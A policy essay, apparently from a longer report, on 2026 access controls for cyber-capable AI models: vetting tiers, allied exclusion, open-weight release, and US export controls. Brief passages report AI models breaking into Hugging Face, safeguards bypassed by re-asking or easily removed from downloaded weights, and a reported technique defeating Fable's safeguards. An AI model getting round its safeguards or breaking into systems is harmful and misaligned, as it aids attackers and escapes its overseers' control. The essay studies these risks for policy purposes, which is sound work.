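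These checks establish who an applicant is and what they have done before, but not what they will do next. A thief may also steal an approved account. The limits on users, the monitoring and the rule that digital keys expire within a week are meant to address these risks, and they probably matter more than the identity check once someone has access.

### How OpenAI's programme differs

Anthropic first gave access to a list of partners, while OpenAI started by taking applications. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, with an automated identity check, and added higher tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that cyber capabilities should reach defenders broadly but that access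 should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

The programmes have since become more alike. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that on 30 April OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, and TechCrunch observed that OpenAI had earlier disparaged Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI now calls its two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but the more capable Astra models keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Anthropic gives individuals broader model access, since even its lowest tier includes Mythos, though with more safeguards than the higher tiers.

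Anthropic also tells applicants more about how it decides, publishing the evidence it accepts and its target times. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or give details of why it failed, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals' access, but those people had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

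### Who was left out in spring 2026

The complaints came mostly from governments and financial regulators that feared attacks on systems they could not test with the same tools. By 11 May, the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Mythos and had met with Anthropic four or five times (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access "on equal terms". Another member, Sandro Gozi, argued that Europe could not rely on private companies or decisions made elsewhere to understand its own weaknesses. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to the Commission's AI Office and to European businesses and governments. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

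Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which helps supervise the country's banks, called for European access, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, instead called an emergency meeting, described the threat as "unprecedented" and told banks to coordinate their response. In Singapore, a minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would "always have early access to every frontier model". His remark seems more like a plan to manage without access than a demand for it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that making such models broadly available would be a systemic risk.

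In comments to Schaefer, Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defended Anthropic's choice. He suggested that a short list of excellent testers reduces the risk of a leak, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". This is a reasonable way to choose testers in an emergency, but as a lasting rule it would be circular, because an office that never gets a model to test can't build a record.

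The EU's position improved in June, though accounts differ on how much. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access in the June expansion. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also mentions an agreement on ENISA from early June. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that on 1 July the Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through Glasswing. These accounts may both be right, since ENISA and the Commission are separate bodies and the export order had interrupted foreign access in between.

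### What Anthropic decided and what the White House asked for

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview and chose the first partners. In April it mentioned discussions with American officials about the model, but it presented the programme as its own. According to ORF Middle East, Anthropic proposed within weeks to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120, but the White House blocked this, citing national security and the supply of computing power.

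The White House's objection helps explain why European institutions still had no access in May. It doesn't explain why all eleven launch partners were American, because Anthropic had named them before the dispute. Anthropic wrote at the time that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", so it probably considered nationality from the start. It may also have begun with the companies whose software is most widely used, many of which are American.

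Since June, Anthropic's decisions about access have been harder to separate from the government's. Anthropic made the second expansion after several weeks of work with the government and others, and promised to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". When the export order ended, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, with the government's approval. Officials now help review every application for the Specialized tier, so a foreign electricity company that is refused access may not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to the US government.

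### Three applicants

A large American bank would have been well placed to get access at every stage. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, and eight of the first 17 organisations that OpenAI named in April were big American financial companies. Under the October rules, such a bank can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report as evidence of its security programme, and it probably already employs certified testers. If it tests interbank payment systems, it can also apply for the top tier.

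A hospital in a poor country would have failed the test Anthropic used in June, because no single hospital serves 100 million people. It had a better chance by October, because Defense Access is open to operators of critical infrastructure and requires only a paid plan, proof of registration, basic account security and a description of the applicant's security work. The description may be the obstacle, since a hospital with one overworked computer technician has little security work to describe. The hospital could use Fable without vetting to read its logs and plan its updates, though no tier of access provides staff to install them. Using Fable this way might help the hospital more than a tool for writing exploits would.

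Access changed most for independent researchers. In April a lone researcher had little chance of joining Glasswing, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through another programme. Anthropic's verification scheme was quicker. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Since October, independent researchers have been able to use Mythos for defensive work if they have a passport and a paid plan. They still can't use it to write exploits, however skilled they are, because individuals can't apply for the middle tier. A one-person company might qualify if it has a recent credit for finding a flaw and meets the security requirements, so access can depend on whether a researcher has formed a company rather than on whether they are safe.

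### Does choosing by risk favour the large and the rich?

Choosing users by how many people an attack on them could hurt favours large organisations by design. This is reasonable because repairs to widely used software also protect others who rely on it, such as a hospital's patients. Early results support this argument. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

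But the size of a possible disaster is a poor measure of how much good access would do. Suppose an attack on a bank would cost $10 billion, and access to Mythos cuts the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8%. Access is then worth $20 million a year. An attack on a hospital would cost only $20 million, but because the hospital's defences are weak, access might cut the yearly chance from 20% to 10%, which is worth $2 million a year. If only one place is left, the bank should get it. But a thousand such hospitals would together gain $2 billion a year, a hundred times as much as the bank. These numbers are invented, and a thousand hospitals would also mean a thousand more accounts to check and protect, but the example illustrates how a developer that ranks applicants one at a time can keep overlooking the group with the most to gain.

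Wealth helps applicants pass vetting because some of the accepted evidence costs money. A company's own testing team, for example, can use a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year to prove that the company has a serious security programme. Some of the richest companies in the world could also draw on Glasswing's $100 million in credits, while open-source security groups received $4 million in donations. The credits may have persuaded busy companies to start quickly, but Apple and Microsoft could have paid for their own use.

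Anthropic's published rules don't list nationality as a formal criterion, but it could still affect who gets access through the American government's role in the top tier and through OpenAI's regional limits. Access spread to more than 15 countries in June, which counts against the charge that Anthropic wanted to serve only Americans. Settling the matter would require comparing similar applicants from different countries, which outsiders can't do without figures on who applied and who got in.

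### The developers' reply and possible remedies

The developers can fairly answer that the exclusions were temporary. In April no company had safeguards precise enough to let everyone use a model like Mythos, and Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A slow, perfectly fair selection would have used up the head start that the selected users were meant to get. This is a strong defence of the first list, but a much weaker one of a permanent scheme, which has time to develop proper procedures.

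Anthropic has already published its criteria. Both companies could also easily publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals, broken down by country and size of organisation. These figures would reveal little to an attacker and would let others check whether the rules favour particular groups.

Appeals are harder because a company that explains every refusal teaches impostors what to fix. This may be why OpenAI doesn't give details of its checks. An outside reviewer could avoid this problem by reading the file in confidence and telling the applicant only whether the decision stands. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals, though it would need members from outside the United States for European or Indian applicants to trust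 it.

People without access to the model can also benefit from its defensive use. Quartz (2026) reported that in May, after pressure from lawmakers and others worried about smaller organisations, Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules so that Glasswing partners could share their findings with outsiders. In August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. These customers can't give the model instructions, so it would be much harder for them to use it for attacks.

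The scanning tool suits software companies better than hospitals, which mostly run programs that other people wrote. Hospitals benefit more from the part of the August plan that lets security firms build Mythos into products that look for intrusions and recommend repairs. If Anthropic paid for some of those products in poor countries, as it paid for its first partners' use of Mythos, it would reach defenders that its June criterion missed.

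## Models whose weights anyone can download

Vetting, monitoring and staged release all depend on the developer keeping the weights. A developer who publishes them loses control over who uses the model and how. Many users want open weights for that reason, so open release is the hardest case for anyone who supports both broad access and responsible development.

### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

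A hospital that uses a hosted model to summarise patient records has to send them to someone else's servers, and it can lose access to the model. If it downloads a model's weights instead, it can run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own files, without any data returning to the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that the provider can't change or retire a model that someone has downloaded. The hospital's system would therefore have kept running through an order like the one that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June.

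Some safety research also needs access to a model's weights, and some cyber defence may too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A download doesn't usually include the training data. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum from closed to open source, and developers of fully open-source models also disclose their data and code. Without the data and code, a hospital that downloads a model can't rebuild it or check what went into it.

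The hospital also needs computers. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the 1.56-terabyte weights of its Kimi K3 model in July. Just holding them in memory would take about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users will rent access instead. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found seven companies already offering K3 through one marketplace, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Renting frees the hospital from depending on any one supplier but puts its records back on someone else's servers. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that those that fit on a consumer graphics chip reach the level of frontier models within a year.

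Users also have no say in the next model. Moonshot decides what to train, whether to publish it and under what licence, and it has already tightened its terms. Its K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected, a technology blog, called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. TechInformed notes that the limits don't apply to internal use, so the hospital would be unaffected.

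### The argument for a limit

People who want to restrict open release above some level of capability usually rely on four claims:

1. The capability is dangerous.
2. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. A restriction would keep the capability from attackers for long enough to matter.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate about danger should focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. They found that research at the time was insufficient to estimate it for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They proposed a six-step assessment, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. An assessor specifies the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The assessor then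 gives evidence of the risk the release adds, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

A recent test of Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, shows how the steps work. The threat is an attacker who reads a security fix for the Firefox browser after its maker, Mozilla, publishes it but before users receive the update. Skilled people could turn such fixes into attacks long before AI. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working one-click exploits from unshipped fixes for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The main defence is to ship updates quickly, so Mozilla could respond by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. It is still uncertain how many attackers previously lacked the skill or the money, and how many could have got the same help from a hosted model.

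This evidence is much better than anything available in 2024, and it supports the claim about danger for at least some attacks. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

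K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. Even that low success rate isn't very reassuring, because someone with the weights can keep trying for the price of the computing power. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders, a risk the simulation did not include.

The evidence for biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but answering more questions doesn't necessarily help anyone in a laboratory.

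### Can safeguards survive publication?

Current safeguards mostly don't prevent misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. Refusal training is the main safeguard that stays with a downloaded model, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI hardly needed to do this in its own tests. The safeguards on K3 and GLM-5.2 didn't stop either model from helping to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

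In 2025 and 2026, researchers were trying to build protection into the weights themselves. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining has less dangerous knowledge to restore. Another is to confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the public version. Amodei has described research on modular training by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio as promising. AISI believes that no current approach guarantees safety but that several could reduce the risk, especially in combination.

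The practical measure of a safeguard's durability is how much data, skill and money someone needs to remove it. A safeguard that costs $5 million to remove would stop most criminals but few governments. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data will probably work better for biology than for hacking. A model can write excellent software without being trained on how to grow a virus, but it can't easily learn to repair security flaws without also learning to recognise them.

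### What irreversibility does and doesn't prove

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is irreversible. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry's main defence of open weights, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Because releasing weights is irreversible, a developer has reason to wait when better evidence is on its way, though not indefinitely. A developer that holds back this month can still publish next month. Moonshot, for example, launched K3 on its own servers on 16 July and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their first assessment on 23 July, so outsiders had some test results before the release became permanent. But eleven days is very short, and nothing obliged Moonshot to change its plans in response to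 the findings. A longer hosted period that ended with an agreed test would inconvenience users little.

An old model also becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find. This helps somewhat in cybersecurity, where organisations that install updates become harder to attack each month. It helps much less in biology, where people don't become less vulnerable on their own.

### How many months behind?

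Whether a restriction would delay attackers depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates of this gap range from about three to eight months. The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
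|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

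The estimates differ partly because the methods differ. For its May estimate, Epoch AI found, for each day, the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open one. If it had required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag would have been six months instead of four. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the cyber gap narrowed by its own measure. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, since the two groups use different tests.

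The true gap in general ability may be larger than measured. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that developers of closed models don't release everything they have. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

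AISI also cautions that past lags don't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and a lag of six or seven months puts its cyber ability at the level of early 2026, before that jump. If open developers keep up the same pace, though, people could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by about May or June 2027 and run it without safeguards, as AISI ran Astra in the Zero Energy test.

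### What a delay would buy

A restriction on open release would lengthen this period but not make it permanent. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each month owners fix 15% of those still vulnerable. About 377,000 would remain vulnerable after six months and about 232,000 after nine. Extending the period from six months to nine would therefore protect about 145,000 more computers, which is a worthwhile gain. In biology, where defences take far longer to prepare, a restriction would have to last much longer to be useful.

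The delay also depends on which developers follow the rule. The strongest open models in the tests above are all Chinese, so an American rule that bound only American developers would currently delay attackers very little. It would matter more if an American company were about to publish a stronger model. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve even less, as Amodei pointed out, because it would restrict legitimate businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers. No new rule can recall the cheap open models that Britain's cyber agency has already seen attackers using.

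Attackers might also prefer an open model to a slightly better closed one because it is cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But defenders benefit from the same prices, and a restriction would delay them too. A small security firm that can't get vetted access might lose its best tool, while the companies in Project Glasswing would lose nothing.

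Together, the four claims support a narrow rule better than a broad one. There is a good case for holding back weights when tests find a capability well beyond existing open models, defenders can use the time for specific repairs, and most of the developers who could release something similar are bound too, a condition that is not currently met.

### Who wants what

The letter that Nvidia hosts, dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. By early August it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). K3's release had alarmed Silicon Valley, and the signatories feared that the US government would respond by restricting open models. They argue that open weights lower costs, keep a few companies from controlling AI, and let more people find and fix its faults. They also argue that closed models can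 be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and this summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are some evidence for that.

Their comparison with open-source software is weaker. Programmers can spot a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can find one in a model by reading a trillion numbers. Fixes to open-source code reach users through updates, while a developer can't oblige anyone to replace a downloaded model with a safer one.

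The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, takes a position similar to the letter's. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent defender of open models, has long argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, just as it treats an electric motor differently in a blender and in a guided bomb. This approach works well when regulators can find whoever builds the harmful application, but less well when thousands of anonymous people have the technology and a single attack could do severe harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* goes further than either, arguing for openness by default even for the most capable models because caution would leave everyone dependent on a few firms' paid services. Elizabeth Seger, whose work distinguished democratising the use of AI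 from democratising its governance, also considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

OpenAI signed the letter, though only days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with the critics. In September Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He wants binding rules for the few laboratories with the most capable systems, and observes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than capability. His position is coherent while open models stay behind, but he expects them to approach today's frontier. If a law then requires developers to monitor the use of any model with Astra's abilities, it will rule out publishing such a model's weights, even if Congress doesn't call it open-weights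 policy.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputes the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the biggest companies. Anthropic would certainly gain from weaker open competitors, but its argument could still be right. Amodei says less about what should happen if an open model fails the test and its developer has no lasting safeguard. Logically, the developer would have to withhold the weights, which amounts to a ban on publishing that one model.

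Others argue for thresholds more directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment, and finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when to publish. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. An August article in Tech Policy Press called bans "a terrible idea" but opposed exempting open models from the duty to reduce risks. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk has so far reportedly exempted open models, which have the fewest working safeguards.

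The Chinese developers have kept publishing weights, and the limits in Moonshot's licence protect its revenue rather than the public. Their government may add other kinds of limits. Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for security and "controllability" when he encouraged open source in July, and concluded that China had not yet decided how to balance these aims. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that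 discover flaws.

Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported. So China seems to want to supervise open releases rather than end them. If the final rules did stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest hacking models, that would probably delay attackers more than any law Congress could pass.

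## When governments decide who may use a model

A government can also restrict a hosted model by ordering its developer to do so. The US government did so in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, raised a legal question that no court has answered, and made America's allies wonder how far they could rely on American AI.

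### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The director of the US National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. Under the order, these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

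Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). That draft allowed a review of up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the signed order a step in the right direction, but he told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

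The government acted against Anthropic ten days later, though under a different law. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the interruption at two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* puts it at roughly three. The executive order, the government's letters and Anthropic's announcements give the exact dates.

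| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign person gets either model, and Anthropic shuts both down worldwide |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
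| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Lutnick's first letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It gave no details of the security concern, but the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

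Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress". He exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had repaired its safeguards and promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside them, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

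### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Just Security called the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national worldwide.

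Export controls on a model could apply to foreigners inside the United States as "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its Boston office, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the code stays in the United States.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the government's legal position on this point looks weak. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud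 software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

The department could reply that a model's answers give away part of the model. A rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

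The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. This could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such items. The government has a better case for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since giving someone the weights probably counts as a release.

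The provisions that Lutnick cited raise further problems. One concerns military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is a weak basis for requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice requirements for such controls.

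Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access returned, as its law firm reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export, so the department can claim again that it is.

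### The government's case and the objections

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also said that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to Axios, the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

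There is a reasonable case for acting fast. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards had failed, every day of public access would have helped more attackers. A developer with sales at stake is also a poor judge of its own product. Because Anthropic kept the weights, the government could reverse a mistaken order within days, but it couldn't undo an attack it had wrongly allowed.

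Anthropic's main objection concerned marginal risk. It tested the reported technique and found that several less capable models could do the same things, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the order took a useful tool away from defenders while keeping almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of their opinion, but it is awkward for Kessler, who named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the department.

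Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lutnick runs a different department, so the ruling doesn't prove that he was retaliating too.

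In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects that the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claim about another company's product, and no remedy milder than a ban. He proposes an agency, set up by law and protected from industry and political pressure, that would review the security of all comparable models. His argument doesn't depend on personal animosity having been a factor, though he thinks an observer could reasonably see it as one.

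The episode also made voluntary reviews less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the procedure in the June executive order. A developer has a strong incentive to agree to a review if it expects that refusing would lead to a licence requirement.

### Government-approved first users

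Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI did so without being ordered to. Axios' source said that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The American government had never before asked a developer to limit a model ahead of its launch.

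OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had told the government who was taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 partners. An approval requirement goes further than reporting because it gives part of the company's choice of customers to officials who have published no criteria.

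OpenAI complied but objected in public. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the fastest way to a wide release, which Altman hoped would follow a couple of weeks later. An extra round of testing is worth a two-week delay. But 20 partners is less than half the number Anthropic chose for Mythos in April, and a hospital or a foreign bank had no way to apply.

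### Britain's testers wait their turn

The June order cut off allied organisations ten days after Anthropic brought them into Project Glasswing. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but under Lutnick's letter it would have needed an American licence to use the model again.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access.

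Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies".

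Security is a fair reason to test a model at home first, but it doesn't explain some of the facts well. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so AISI would have been waiting for models that were already on the market. Official testers may get versions with fewer safeguards, which would justify some extra care, but a leak from Britain's institute seems unlikely.

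The request delays British tests but doesn't forbid them. AISI had examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and by December it had run both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which would be hard to arrange without OpenAI's help. A rule that put American testers first would do little harm if they needed only a few days, but it would do more if they were slow or missed something the British would have found. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI.

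Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had trouble getting access. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks and after Anthropic had released the model's successor.

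### What allies can do

Allies' options depend on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out four scenarios. These differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

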